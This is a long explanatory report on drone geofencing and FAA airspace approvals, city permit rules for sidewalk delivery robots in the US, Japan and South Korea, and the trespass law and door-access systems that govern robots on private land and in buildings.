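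The mismatch between the maps is a weak reason for removing the blocks, since DJI could have redrawn the blocked areas to follow the FAA's map. The delays are a better reason, although DJI could have avoided most of them by unlocking drones automatically after FAA approval. That would have taken time and money, and DJI had no legal duty to run a geofence. Welsh also cited the work of managing requests from authorised users, according to The Watch's *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports*.

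Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticized the change. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* quotes him as writing that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had made aviation safer. According to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, he expected the change to matter most among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. This is compatible with Welsh's remark about bad actors, because most people who stray into closed airspace probably mean no harm.

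DJI told Hunterbrook Media that Remote ID now gives the authorities the tools to enforce the rules. But Remote ID helps only after take-off, and a GAO audit found that local police knew little about it. Engadget also pointed to drones under 250 grams, which lost their geofence too. Hobbyists can fly these without Remote ID, so a warning is all that replaced the geofence.

Some critics linked the timing to the American debate about banning new DJI drones. DJI denied this, and it had made the same change in Europe a year earlier, which supports the denial.

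### Did incursions rise?

The available counts do not show whether more drones entered restricted airspace after DJI's American change, which took effect two weeks into 2025. According to the trade site Drone Industry Review (2025), the FAA counted 327 illegal incursions near airports in the first quarter of 2024 and 411 in the first quarter of 2025. This rise of about 26% appears to support the critics.

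But the number of sightings then fell to 320 in the first quarter of 2026, slightly below the figure from before the change, according to *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026). The second quarter had 617 sightings in 2025 and 601 in 2026. Sightings rise in warm weather, so the near-doubling in Magill's title is mostly seasonal.

These figures count unconfirmed sightings, and the rise in early 2025 followed the New Jersey scare, when people were probably quicker to report a light in the sky. The figures therefore show no lasting rise, but they are too crude to rule one out. The Palisades collision happened four days before DJI's new policy took effect in the United States, although DroneXL (2026) presents it as a test of that policy.

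DJI said there was "no evidence of increased risk" in the EU after it removed its flight blocks there, but it published no figures. Because the European rollout was staggered, a researcher could test this claim by comparing incursions in France and Germany during early 2024 with those in countries that still had the blocks. In the United States, ASSURE predicted that incursions would increase, but its A50 study had stopped collecting data two months before the change.

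### Automatic approvals near airports

Suppose the office block is a few miles from an airport, in controlled airspace, where a drone operator needs the FAA's permission to fly. The photographer uses an app to request a flight over the block, up to 100 feet, between 2 and 3 p.m. The app sends the request to the FAA's Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC), which checks it against the height limit for that spot and any temporary restrictions, and usually approves it almost at once.

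The height limits come from a grid over each airport, with squares about 900 metres from north to south. Air traffic specialists set a maximum height for each square, usually in steps of 50 or 100 feet, and the limits are generally lower closer to the airfield. LAANC covered more than 726 airports when ASSURE wrote its report. It issued 540,674 approvals in 2023, about 92% of them automatically and the rest after further coordination. The researchers found that the grids did not seem to account for helipads, such as those at hospitals, so operators still have to look out for helicopters themselves.

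LAANC records show where somebody had permission to fly. To learn how many flights have permission, researchers need to compare these records with the drones they detect.

### Matching flights with approvals

A50 made this comparison at three airports. It checked whether each flight that its Remote ID receivers detected over the grid had approval for that square at that time.

| Airport | Flights that matched an approval | Flights that went above the square's height limit | Approvals issued during the study year |
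|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, Indiana | 19% | 53% | 282 |
| Terre Haute, Indiana | 32% | 26% | 838 |
| Daytona Beach, Florida | 53% | 48% | 3,344 |

A flight with no matching LAANC record may still be lawful, because the FAA also approves flights through individual airspace authorisations and certificates that LAANC does not record. ASSURE knew of no good measure of how many flights use these approvals. Some drones near Daytona Beach seemed to be surveying a warehouse construction site or training students, and regular work like this may well have had standing permission.

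Approvals clustered at the edges of the grids, while the detected flights clustered nearer the airports. This could mean that professionals with other permissions fly close to the runways, or that careless people fly there without permission. The many flights above the height limits are more worrying, although other permissions could cover some of those too.

A match also does not prove that a flight was lawful. The team matched flights to approvals by place and time, so a flight without permission could match someone else's approval. Daytona Beach issued nearly 12 times as many approvals as Columbus, and some lasted up to 12 hours, so accidental matches were more likely there. This may explain part of its higher percentage.

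In an earlier study at Daytona Beach, only 19 of 271 flights (7%) over 30 days in 2019 had a LAANC approval, according to *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval*, an announcement from Embry-Riddle, whose researchers did the study. The equipment detected only DJI drones. The later figure of 53% may reflect wider use of LAANC, but the studies used different receivers and detected different mixes of drones, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

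DJI's geofence was in force during both studies, but its drones still made flights without LAANC approval. This is unsurprising, since the geofence did not follow the FAA's map and users could unlock some zones themselves. Neither study could count the flights that the geofence prevented, because a drone that never takes off does not appear in the data.

A drone flying inside a temporary restriction may have permission to be there. On 24 July 2024 the FAA closed airspace over Indianapolis for the movements of an important visitor, and A50's receivers detected two drones there during the closure. Some of the flying was within a tenth of a nautical mile (about 185 metres) of the centre of the restricted area. Because one drone had a clear view of the protected site, ASSURE suspected that it belonged to the police, who were exempt on active missions. The team was slightly more concerned about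 the other, which had a poor view and flew about two blocks from its operator. Remote ID messages don't include flight permissions, so the researchers couldn't tell which drones were allowed to be there.

### Geo-awareness in Europe

EU member states can designate geographical zones where they forbid or limit drone flights, and they must publish the zones in a common digital format. Drones with class marks C1 to C3 must have a function called geo-awareness, which lets the operator load the zones and warns of a possible breach, but EU law does not require it to block the flight. The function must also warn the operator when the drone's positioning is too poor for it to work.

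A manufacturer may also add a geofence, provided that it doesn't make the flight less safe and that the operator can see when it is blocking the drone. DJI's European change therefore replaced a voluntary limit with a warning. Many older drones without a class mark don't need geo-awareness, but their operators must still obey the zones.

### Restrictions over fixed sites

In 2016 Congress told the FAA to create a process for the owners of sites such as refineries, chemical plants and amusement parks to request restrictions on drones overhead. The FAA took nearly ten years to publish a proposal. In the meantime it used other restrictions, some temporary. In December 2024, for example, it restricted drone flights over 51 utility sites in New Jersey and New York. According to Popular Science, the FAA was concerned that people were pointing lasers at drones, which could endanger the pilots of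 crewed aircraft.

The FAA's *Designation—Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft* (2026) proposes a process for restricting drone flights over critical infrastructure. A restriction could not extend beyond the applicant's property line or, in most cases, above 400 feet. Applicants would have to operate critical infrastructure in one of 16 sectors, explain what a drone could damage, and show that a restriction was necessary. The FAA would also consider whether they had taken ordinary precautions, such as controlling access on the ground. The owner of a typical office block would probably not qualify, since the definition of critical infrastructure covers assets whose loss would debilitate the country.

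A standard restriction would keep out hobbyists but still let many other drones through. Commercial operators could cross the site if they broadcast Remote ID, took the shortest practicable time and notified the site. Special restrictions would protect federal security sites and other places that a federal security agency or the FAA sponsors, and state prisons might also qualify. These restrictions would be stricter, requiring operators to get permission from both the responsible agency and the FAA, and a violation could be a crime.

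The FAA describes these restrictions as a "virtual no trespassing sign". They would not create a geofence or give a site's owner any new power to detect or stop drones. The agency expects them to keep law-abiding operators away, though not necessarily malicious ones, so that guards and police can concentrate on the drones that remain. As with silence, this depends on how many lawful operators know and follow the rule. The notification requirement should help by giving guards a list of expected flights. The proposal also calls for Remote ID receivers to monitor the sites.

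Manufacturers could load the FAA's public list of restricted sites into their software and choose whether to warn operators or block the drone. The FAA estimates that the scheme would cost $21 million to $31 million a year, or about $2,300 to $3,400 per site, if more than 9,000 sites obtained restrictions. The agency set a comment deadline of 6 July 2026 and later extended it.

### Which unwelcome machines a geofence stops

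Geofences work best on careless owners. The drone stops at the boundary even if its operator has never looked at an airspace map, as long as the drone's map is current and its positioning works. A warning will also turn back many of these owners, but not those who routinely dismiss alerts. The Independent reports that experts want the FAA to consider requiring all manufacturers to include geofences, and the best argument for this requirement is its effect on careless owners.

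An operator who knowingly breaks the law may ignore a warning, but a block is at least an obstacle. Unlocking it through a verified account leaves a record, and avoiding it means altering the drone or buying one without a geofence, as a determined smuggler may well do. In Terre Haute, A50's receivers recorded a drone flying over a federal prison and a county jail while DJI's blocks were still in force, although ASSURE did not establish that the flight was illegal.

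A geofence does not depend on knowing the owner, so it works equally well in an unregistered drone from a shop. Home-built drones have no geofence unless the builder adds one. A rule for manufacturers would not cover every threat, as illustrated by the modified drone that officials recovered near a Pennsylvania electrical substation in 2020 after an apparent attempt to attack the substation.

If a hijacker can only send flight commands to a drone, the geofence should still stop the drone at the boundary. A hijacker who controls the drone's software may be able to switch the geofence off.

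DJI's change matters most for drones that fly with nobody monitoring them. A warning on a phone is useless if the owner has launched the drone and gone home, but a geofence would still stop it. Regulators could require geofences only for unmonitored flights. Photographers and hobbyists would then keep the freedom DJI gave them, and emergency services would avoid the old delays whenever a pilot was at the controls.

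## Permits for delivery robots on pavements

Cities usually approve a delivery company's whole fleet at once, whereas LAANC approves drone flights one at a time. Each permit lasts six months or a year and covers every trip the company's robots make in the approved area. To check whether a robot is allowed on a pavement, an officer has to find out which company runs it and whether that company has a permit.

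Cities differ in how readily they allow delivery robots. *Regulating sidewalk delivery robots as a disruptive new urban technology* (Kovacic, Marvin and While, 2024) identifies prohibitive, permissive and collaborative approaches within California. Without a national robot registry, each city also keeps its own records, so a robot that is lawful in West Hollywood may become unlawful when it crosses a street into Los Angeles.

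### The usual conditions

*Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (LADOT, 2021), from the Los Angeles transport department, sets out most of the conditions that other cities use. In January 2023 the City of Los Angeles (2023) brought in an ordinance that requires operators to hold a permit and follow these rules.

Every robot must display a unique identifier, a toll-free phone number and an email address, so people can report a problem or ask the company to move it. It also needs a sign in raised letters and Braille. A blind person has to touch the robot to read the sign, which is practical when the robot has stalled across the path but not while it is moving.

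LADOT requires at least $1 million of liability insurance per accident and another $1 million of umbrella cover. It also requires a bond of $100 per robot, which the city can use to remove and store robots left in the wrong place. Virginia requires only $100,000 of insurance. In October 2025 a delivery robot hit a cyclist in a Jersey City bike lane, leaving him with a concussion and a broken collarbone, according to the New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center. The bills from a worse injury could exceed Virginia's minimum.

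Speed limits on pavements are mostly around 5 miles per hour (8 km/h), though LADOT allows 15 miles per hour on roads. Some robots can exceed the pavement limit. Serve Robotics, one of the largest American operators, lists top speeds of 7 to 11 miles per hour for its models, so their compliance depends on how the company sets its software.

Weight limits vary more. Los Angeles allows 100 pounds (45 kilograms), and the City of Boston's *Sidewalk delivery robots* sets 150 pounds including cargo for a planned trial of up to 12 robots. The District of Columbia is considering 275 pounds before cargo, according to BillTrack50's *B26-0245* (2025), and the D.C. Council's *Personal Delivery Device Weight Limit Temporary Amendment Act of 2026* (2026) would temporarily raise the limit there. At the same speed, a 275-pound robot hits a person with 2.75 times the energy of a 100-pound one. It is also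 too heavy for most passers-by to lift out of the way if it breaks down.

Applicants in Los Angeles must list the names and locations of any remote operators and prove that they have trained them. They also need a staffed operations centre in the city and a contact who answers at any hour. In an emergency, LADOT can order a company to deactivate and remove all its robots in an area. In 2022, according to the technology news site 404 Media, a Serve robot drove under police tape at Hollywood High School while officers were investigating a reported shooting, which turned out to be a hoax. A quick order to deactivate the company's robots would have helped the officers more than knowing that robot's number.

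Permits can limit crowding by capping fleet sizes. Each company in Los Angeles may base up to 75 robots in each of three neighbourhood council areas, and may add up to three areas that score low on the city's equity index. If the same limit applies in the added areas, the maximum is 450 robots unless LADOT allows more. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands* reports that Serve has 500 robots in 40 Los Angeles neighbourhoods. Either LADOT has allowed Serve to exceed the limit or some of those neighbourhoods lie outside the city.

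Companies must also register every robot in the city's data system before it goes out, and report their routes, collisions, thefts and any hacking of their robots. LADOT keeps the data on individual robots confidential. This protects customers, since delivery routes end at their homes. Police need a court order, subpoena or other legal process to see the data, so an officer who is suspicious of a robot cannot check the city's data on the spot. Companies can still give police information directly, as Serve did in 2023 with footage from one of its robots.

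LADOT can suspend or revoke a permit for any breach, and a company that falsifies its data must wait at least a year to reapply. It is less clear how closely the city checks compliance. In a September motion to the Los Angeles City Council (2025), Eunisses Hernandez pointed out that the city had not reassessed the programme since adopting it, and asked LADOT to analyse who should enforce the rules. Los Angeles City Council's *Transportation Committee Report* (2025) backed the request a month later.

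### From nine robots to no limit

San Francisco's rules are among the strictest. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017) allows companies to use the robots on pavements only for testing. According to San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices*, each company may test up to three robots, with a limit of nine across the city, and a permit lasts 180 days with up to two 90-day extensions. Tests must stay in light-industrial districts and off the streets with the worst injury records. The robots may travel at up to 3 miles per hour, and companies must send the city their data every month. If a breach creates a significant risk to the public, the director of public works must revoke the permit immediately, and the company can never get another.

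A human operator must also stay within 30 feet (9 metres) of the robot, so an officer doesn't have to look up a number to find someone who can explain what the robot is doing and stop it. But the rule makes the robots commercially useless, since the operator could carry the food.

Virginia gives delivery robots the rights and duties of pedestrians. Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington* (2026) explains that the county may not ban them, although it could adopt safety rules, such as keeping them away from hospitals and fire stations. When the robot company Avride prepared to map Arlington's pavements in April 2026, the county had no regulatory control over it. Avride planned to put QR codes on its robots for public feedback. State law requires each robot to show a device number and identify its operator, but the county issues no permits, so an officer has no permit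 records to check these details against.

Kirkland, a city near Seattle, takes a middle course in its *Regulation of Personal Delivery Devices* (2023). Companies first certify themselves to the state, then run a six-month pilot in up to four separate areas, none larger than 5% of the city's land. They may operate between 9 a.m. and 8 p.m., from at most one base per area. After the pilot, they must stop while the city reviews complaints, accidents and how often city staff had to step in.

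Each company gives Kirkland a list of its robots' identifying numbers. The robots must display the city's phone number and email address, so complaints go to the city and not only to the company. This gives the city a better record for its review, but adds a step for a pedestrian who wants a robot moved. Kirkland also requires proof that nobody outside the company can take control of its robots, whereas Los Angeles only requires companies to report hacking after it happens.

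### Japan and South Korea

Japan now requires notification rather than permission for small, slow robots. Under its amended Road Traffic Act, in force since April 2023, remotely operated robots may use pavements at up to 6 km/h if they are no more than 120 centimetres long, 70 wide and 120 high. They must follow pedestrians' traffic rules, give way to people and carry an emergency stop button. At least a week in advance, the operator must tell the prefecture's public safety commission, which supervises the police, where the robot will travel and where its remote operator will be. The commission assigns a number, which the robot must display. Officers can trace that number through their own organisation, whereas police in Los Angeles depend on the company or the transport department.

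Since late 2023, South Korea has allowed outdoor robots that are certified through a safety assessment to use pavements as pedestrians do. Their operators must carry insurance. The scheme covers robots of up to 500 kilograms and 15 km/h, with lower speed limits for heavier ones, so it allows far larger machines than the American cities do. Certification is better evidence than a company's own assurance that a type of robot can brake and avoid people, but an officer cannot tell from it who sent a particular robot or whether the robot has a legitimate reason to be on that street.

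### Chicago's pilot

The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022) describes a small trial in which companies would get a non-renewable two-year permit and operate only in set zones. The city wanted to learn whether robots could replace car trips without inconveniencing other people on the pavement.

The pilot has run longer than planned. In May 2025, an ordinance was proposed to renew Coco Robotics' permit, which was due to expire. A city spokesperson told McDevitt, a reporter for The Daily Line, that the extension would give the company and the city more time to test the business. Coco was then the only operator, and Serve joined later. The pilot now runs until May 2027 unless the council acts, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*.

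Opposition grew as the fleets expanded. Josh Robertson, a North Side resident, liked the robots at first, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. He later petitioned the city to pause the programme until it had published findings on safety and disability access, held a public hearing and set clear rules (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). By 8 December 2025 the petition had more than 2,350 signatures and its website had collected over 350 incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). The city said it was monitoring the effects on safety and mobility.

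In March 2026 two robots, one from each company, broke the glass of bus shelters. Coco told Government Technology that the crash was its first with a structure in more than one million miles of deliveries. On 31 August, a group of Coco's robots blocked a pavement. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that the company apologised and blamed a deployment error that made several robots change route at the same time as they left their station. A fleet cap would not necessarily have prevented this, because a handful of robots can block a pavement. San Francisco's ordinance addresses the problem more directly by allowing the city to set a minimum distance between robots.

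Local politicians can keep robots out of a district. In Chicago's 1st Ward, almost 500 residents answered their alderman's survey and more than 83% strongly disagreed with letting robots operate across the ward, so he refused the expansion (Block Club Chicago's *Why Many Chicagoans Are Saying No To More Delivery Robots*). Such surveys mostly attract people with strong feelings, so the result can't show what the whole ward thinks. Elsewhere in Chicago, Serve Robotics expanded in December 2026 to three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents (CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*, 2026).

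### Fees and new rules in California

Cities increasingly ask what they get in return for letting delivery robots use their pavements. In Los Angeles a company pays $10,000 a year for up to 50 robots and $20,000 for more, which comes to $40 per robot for a fleet of 500. LAist's *Delivery bots* reports that the council is considering a charge for each trip, partly because companies now sell advertising on the robots. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) describes cities that hope to use such income, and the robots' data, to improve pavements.

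Serve told LAist that it pays fees in Los Angeles, Chicago and West Hollywood and would accept similar arrangements elsewhere. West Hollywood has moved from a pilot towards permanent rules. In December 2025 its council took up the city's *Consideration of an Ordinance Establishing Regulations for Personal Delivery Devices* (2025), which paired an ordinance with separate agreements between the city and each eligible company. An officer who can read the company's name on a robot there could ask the city whether that company has one. Nearby Culver City approved a one-year pilot in August 2026, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (2026).

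San José began writing its rules after the robots had arrived. Coco and Serve had 35 robots there by July 2026, according to San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots*. The draft includes yearly permits, a speed limit of 5 miles per hour on pavements, and fines or permit revocation for breaches. It sets no cap, but the city could withhold permits if the number of robots grew too high. DoorDash wants to run a robot about five feet tall in bike lanes at up to 20 miles per hour, which the city would allow only under a separate one-year trial. Officials planned to take the rules to the council in September and start issuing permits in late autumn or winter.

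### Disabled pedestrians

A stopped robot can block a wheelchair user where most people could step around it. In October 2019 the University of Pittsburgh paused tests of robots from Starship, another delivery company, after a student who uses a wheelchair said that one had partly blocked a kerb ramp (Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021)). If the ramp is the only way off the road, even a short stop leaves the person in traffic. The New Jersey centre also cites a CBS report from September 2025 about a West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy who had collided with a robot. At San José's public meeting, several people urged the city to consult disabled residents more.

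Companies and officials reply that robots can benefit the same people. San José officials said deliveries could help people with limited mobility get food and medicine. Jordan Mesch of DoorDash told the meeting that the product would fail unless people felt reasonably comfortable with it. Serve's Vignesh Ram said he welcomed feedback on the Chicago petition, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*.

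The two sides are partly counting different things. Coco's million-mile figure covers crashes with structures, whereas disabled pedestrians mostly complain about blocked paths. The petition's 350 reports do include obstructions, but they come from the petition's own website and nobody has compared them with the number of trips. Cities could settle much of the dispute by requiring companies to log every stop on a kerb ramp or narrow pavement, since the robots already record their positions.

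Kirkland bans robots from pavements narrower than five feet (1.5 metres). When a robot comes within 25 feet of a person, it must sound a warning and move to the right within five seconds, and it must leave a kerb ramp within the same time. Los Angeles forbids robots to wait on kerb ramps, at crossings or at bus stops. Warning sounds help blind pedestrians but can alarm others. A Long Beach resident complained that a Serve robot had blared a siren and flashed red lights at her when she briefly blocked its path.

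These rules depend on the robot working. If it freezes on a ramp, the important condition is how soon the company must fetch it. Kirkland allows 30 minutes after the company learns of the problem, and charges at least $1,500 if city staff have to remove the robot. Los Angeles allows two hours from the city's notice, which is far too long for someone waiting in the road until the ramp is clear. San José's draft calls for removal "within a reasonable amount of time".

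### What an officer could learn beside the robot

| Place | Form of permission | Limit on numbers | What an officer could learn on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Test permit | 3 per company, 9 in the city | Identifier and company contact, and answers from the operator nearby |
| Los Angeles | Yearly permit | 75 per company in each area | Identifier, phone number and email, but not the city's live data |
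| Kirkland | Six-month pilot, then yearly permit | One base per pilot area | City's phone number and email, through which to check the list of robot numbers |
| Arlington, Virginia | State law, no county permit | None | Operator and device number, with no county list to check |
| Chicago | Pilot permit | Set zones | Company, if the robot shows its brand, and whether the street is in a permitted zone |
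| San José (draft) | Yearly permit | No fixed cap | Company, if the robot shows its brand |
| Japan | Notification | None | Number that police can trace to the operator |
| South Korea | Safety certification | None | Whether that type of robot passed the tests |

None of these marks identifies the person steering the robot at the time, and only San Francisco requires that person to be in sight. A mark is also harder to use once the robot has gone. After the Jersey City collision, the robot appeared to start leaving immediately, but a bystander stopped it.

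### Robots without a permit

Cities have acted against unpermitted robots, mostly by writing to the companies. In November 2019, a few days after people saw a FedEx robot on a Manhattan street, New York City's lawyers ordered the company to stop. They cited breaches of several traffic rules, according to Digital Trends' *FedEx's autonomous delivery robot sent packing by New York City*.

Long Beach, California, told Serve that it needed a business licence, but no licence existed for robot deliveries. Serve paused its service in April 2026 at the city's request, according to the Long Beach Post's *Long Beach asks delivery robots to leave while it crafts regulations*. Before that, the city had treated the robots as pedestrians, though it could cite their operators for blocking the pavement or crossing on red, according to another Long Beach Post article.

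Glendale councilman Dan Brotman told LAist that delivery robots "just appeared out of nowhere". *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*, in Restaurant Business, reports that the council voted 3–2 for a moratorium. ABC7 Los Angeles describes the moratorium as drafted but not yet passed, so the two reports may concern different stages.

Enforcement was easy in these cases because FedEx and Serve are known companies with addresses, customers and a reason to stay on good terms with cities. It would be harder against a machine that copies a permitted company's colours and one of its numbers. Kirkland's list would show only that the number exists. In San Francisco, the absence of an operator would show that the robot was unauthorised. In Los Angeles, an officer could check with the company, but would need to get its phone number from LADOT because the contact details on the robot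 could also be false.

Even if the company confirms that the robot is a copy, most of the sanctions in a permit are useless against the copy's operator, who has no permit to revoke, no bond to draw on and probably no insurance to pay anyone the robot injures. The Los Angeles ordinance lists suspension, revocation and a smaller fleet as penalties, which affect only companies that already have a permit. San Francisco can fine anyone who runs a robot without a permit up to $1,000 a day in administrative penalties, if it can find them.

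Los Angeles has faced the same gap with shared scooters and bicycles. In June 2025, LADOT (2025) asked for the power to issue a $20,000 citation per incident to companies that deployed them without a permit. In January 2026, a proposal before the Los Angeles City Council (2026) still called for an analysis of what the penalty should be. A large fine would deter a start-up that wants to skip the paperwork, but not somebody who intends to abandon the robot. The city can remove an abandoned robot and examine it for evidence of its owner, but only at its own expense.

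## Entry to private land, buildings and homes

A city's permit for a delivery robot covers the public pavement. To enter private land, the robot needs the consent of whoever owns or occupies it. The owner's power to refuse entry is called the right to exclude, and owners enforce it by suing for trespass. A person can trespass by sending an object onto land, so a company can't escape liability just because its robot had no driver.

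Consent to enter private land is sometimes implied. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), a case about a police dog on a porch, the US Supreme Court said that visitors may normally walk up to a front door, knock, wait briefly and leave. A robot crossing an office forecourt to deliver a tenant's lunch fits this custom well, but one using the forecourt as a short cut does not. If there is any doubt, an objection from the landlord to the robot's operator should settle it. Basu, Omotubora and Fox argue in *Autonomous delivery robots* that existing law could treat the robots as pedestrians, as Virginia already does on its pavements. Pedestrian status wouldn't permit the short cut, because pedestrians have no right to cross a forecourt either.

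Trespass generally requires an intention to enter the place, but not an intention to break the law. If a company sends a delivery robot across a lawn because the robot's map shows the boundary in the wrong place, the company has probably trespassed. If a wheel fails and the robot rolls onto the lawn, the landowner would usually have to prove carelessness and damage. A robot that picks its own route falls somewhere between these cases, since the company intended the delivery but no person chose to cross the lawn.

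A neighbour's robot in the shared corridor of a block of flats is not obviously trespassing, because residents may use the corridor and take their belongings through it. Whether they may also send a robot through it alone depends mostly on the lease or the building's rules, many of which predate such robots. A ban would be simple, but it would do the most harm to a disabled resident whose robot collects the post. In *Robots, Regulation, and the Changing Nature of Public Space*, Thomasen (2020) similarly argues that lawmakers should avoid rules for robots in public places that create unequal access to a space the robot had opened up.

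When a remote worker steers a home robot, the robot is there with the owner's consent. Trespass law developed around physical entry, and the worker never enters the home, although they can move a heavy machine around it and see through its cameras. If the worker steers the robot into a bedroom that the owner had put off limits, the owner seems to have a stronger claim for invasion of privacy than for trespass, but courts have rarely had to decide this question.

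### Low flight over private land

The leading American case on how far land ownership extends upwards is *United States v. Causby* (1946). The Causbys raised chickens in North Carolina beside an airport that the government leased for military aircraft. Planes came in 83 feet (25 metres) above their land, and frightened chickens flew into the walls and died. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the old doctrine that a landowner owns the air all the way up, because it would make every transcontinental flight a trespass. But the Court held that the owner must have control of the "immediate reaches" of the air above the land, according to the Federalist Society's summary. The flights had ended the Causbys' chicken business, so the government owed them compensation.

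The Court did not set a height, and different parts of its reasoning lead to different answers for drones. A drone hovering 60 feet above a garden is lower than the planes that flew over the Causbys' land, which favours the gardener. But it does far less harm to the use of the land, especially if it comes once and leaves after five minutes, which favours the operator. *Causby* was also a claim against the government for taking property, not a dispute between neighbours. In *Drone Debate*, the law professor Michael Froomkin argues that drones should need the resident's consent to cross private land, mainly because of the risk to privacy. His opponent, Ryan Calo, would allow the flights to encourage innovation.

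The University of Texas System lists 24 states that have adopted drone privacy laws of some kind since 2013, on subjects such as trespass, filming and harassment. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes, landowners own the space above their land, but aircraft may fly through it unless they are so low that they interfere with the existing use of the land or endanger people below. The statutes also prohibit landing without consent except in an emergency.

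Nevada also lets an owner or lawful occupier sue over drone flights below 250 feet, with some exceptions. Under *NV Rev Stat § 493.103* (2019), the drone's owner or operator must have flown it that low over the property at least once before and have been notified that the occupier did not authorise this. The provision therefore doesn't cover a first flight, however intrusive. Giving notice can also be difficult, because Remote ID shows a resident where the operator is but not who they are. The resident has to object in person or ask the police for help.

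Federal law may limit what states and cities can do. In 2017 a federal court struck down a rule in Newton, Massachusetts, that required the owner's permission for drone flights below 400 feet over private property, because it conflicted with federal control of airspace. A trespass claim is probably less likely to conflict with federal law than a city-wide ban, since state courts have long heard such claims, but the exact limits on state and local power are still unsettled.

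Government drones raise the separate question of whether flying over someone's land is a search that needs a warrant. Long Lake Township in Michigan used a drone to photograph Todd and Heather Maxon's salvage yard without their permission. The state's appeals court thought people would reasonably expect such a flight to be a trespass, according to Ole Miss Air and Space Law's *Drone Photos in Contention Before Michigan Supreme Court*. In May 2024 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 7–0 for the township, allowing it to use the photographs without deciding whether the flight was an unreasonable search. The court held that the rule excluding unlawfully obtained evidence did not apply to a civil dispute over junk, according to Insurance Journal's *Michigan Supreme Court Rules Against Couple in Drone Surveillance Case* (2024). *Peeping Town* (Massa, 2025) describes the case as the first in which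 a court considered drone surveillance under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

### How buildings admit robots

Building owners can enforce their wishes more directly, because doors stay shut until something opens them. The simplest arrangement is for a guard to walk the robot to the tenant's floor. This needs no new equipment and keeps someone beside the robot's stop button, but it uses the labour the robot was meant to save. Alternatively, the building's own robot can collect parcels at the entrance, so that outside robots never get past the lobby.

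Japanese industry has written common standards for lifts and security doors used by robots that travel alone. A 2025 booklet from the economy ministry, METI, describes the door standard. The robot waits at a set position while its server registers with the building's access-control server to use the door. Once the door's alarm is disarmed, the robot requests opening and passes through. The system then confirms that the door has closed, rearms the alarm and ends the registration. Confirming that the door has closed matters because a person could follow the robot in.

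The booklet divides an office building into five zones, from the public space outside to restricted offices, with authentication between them. A delivery robot might go only as far as a tenant's front door, while a cleaning robot might enter the tenant's empty floor at night. In a trial by the security company ALSOK, published in 2024, a cleaning robot and a guard robot crossed four zones through an automatic door, a turnstile-like gate and an electric lock. The trial used one shared interface and marked a place for the robots to go in an emergency. It showed that the equipment worked together, but did not test whether an intruder could misuse it.

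Singapore has a national standard for the same connections, *Data exchange between robots, lifts and automated doorways to enable autonomous operations* (Singapore Standards, 2025). It also covers fires and power cuts, when a robot stuck in a lift could delay an evacuation.

Both the METI booklet and the Singapore standard concern how the systems communicate. The Japanese door standard connects two servers, so the door depends on the robot's server for information about the machine in front of it. A landlord who wants to check the machine itself needs an additional test, such as sending the robot a random number and verifying its signed reply.

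Logs let the landlord investigate after an entry. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) recommends that access-control systems record entries and newly added IDs, and that only administrators can delete those records. Recording new IDs is as important as recording entries because an intruder could create an ID instead of stealing one.

Many buildings have no electronic link that lets robots operate the doors and lifts. Schulze, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings*, tested a robot with an arm that opened ordinary doors and pressed lift buttons in a care home and a university building. A humanoid could in principle do the same. This works wherever the doors are unlocked, but it leaves no record of the visit and provides no way to admit one robot while refusing another.

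### Shared badges and single-task credentials

Giving a robot a staff badge is the quickest way to get it through a locked door. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* (Valner, Masnavi and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of a similar method at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia, where a robot carried blood samples from intensive care to the laboratory. The hospital's doors had no central control system, so the team mounted a key card on a small motor beside one door, and the motor swiped the card when the robot arrived. The robot completed its deliveries, but the team acknowledged that leaving the card exposed was a security threat. They also noted that most hospitals lack doors and lifts that software can control, and that rewiring a door may break local security rules.

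A shared badge opens the same doors for anyone who holds it, and the log can't show which robot or person used it. If someone steals it, the hospital has to replace it everywhere at once. The hospital could instead give each robot its own credential that works only for its current job. *Flexible, Decentralized Access Control for Smart Buildings with Smart Contracts* (2020) proposed something similar for people, modelled on airline boarding passes, which admit a named passenger to one flight. The paper also notes that anyone allowed into a room can usually reach its sensors and controls, which landlords may overlook. A robot with an arm could reach them too, but a wheeled robot with a camera and no arm could mostly only look at them.

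### A hospital with twenty robots

Suppose a hospital has 20 delivery robots and 80 controlled doors. Under broad permissions, every robot carries the same badge, which opens all the doors and calls all the lifts at any hour. Under narrow permissions, a robot gets a new credential for each delivery. To take antibiotics from the pharmacy to ward 12, it gets a credential that opens four doors and calls one lift for 30 minutes.

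A thief could use a stolen badge to open any of 80 doors, 24 hours a day, until the hospital noticed, but could use a stolen single-job credential to open at most four doors for half an hour. If robot 7's key is stored in a protected chip, the thief would probably have to take the whole robot to use the key.

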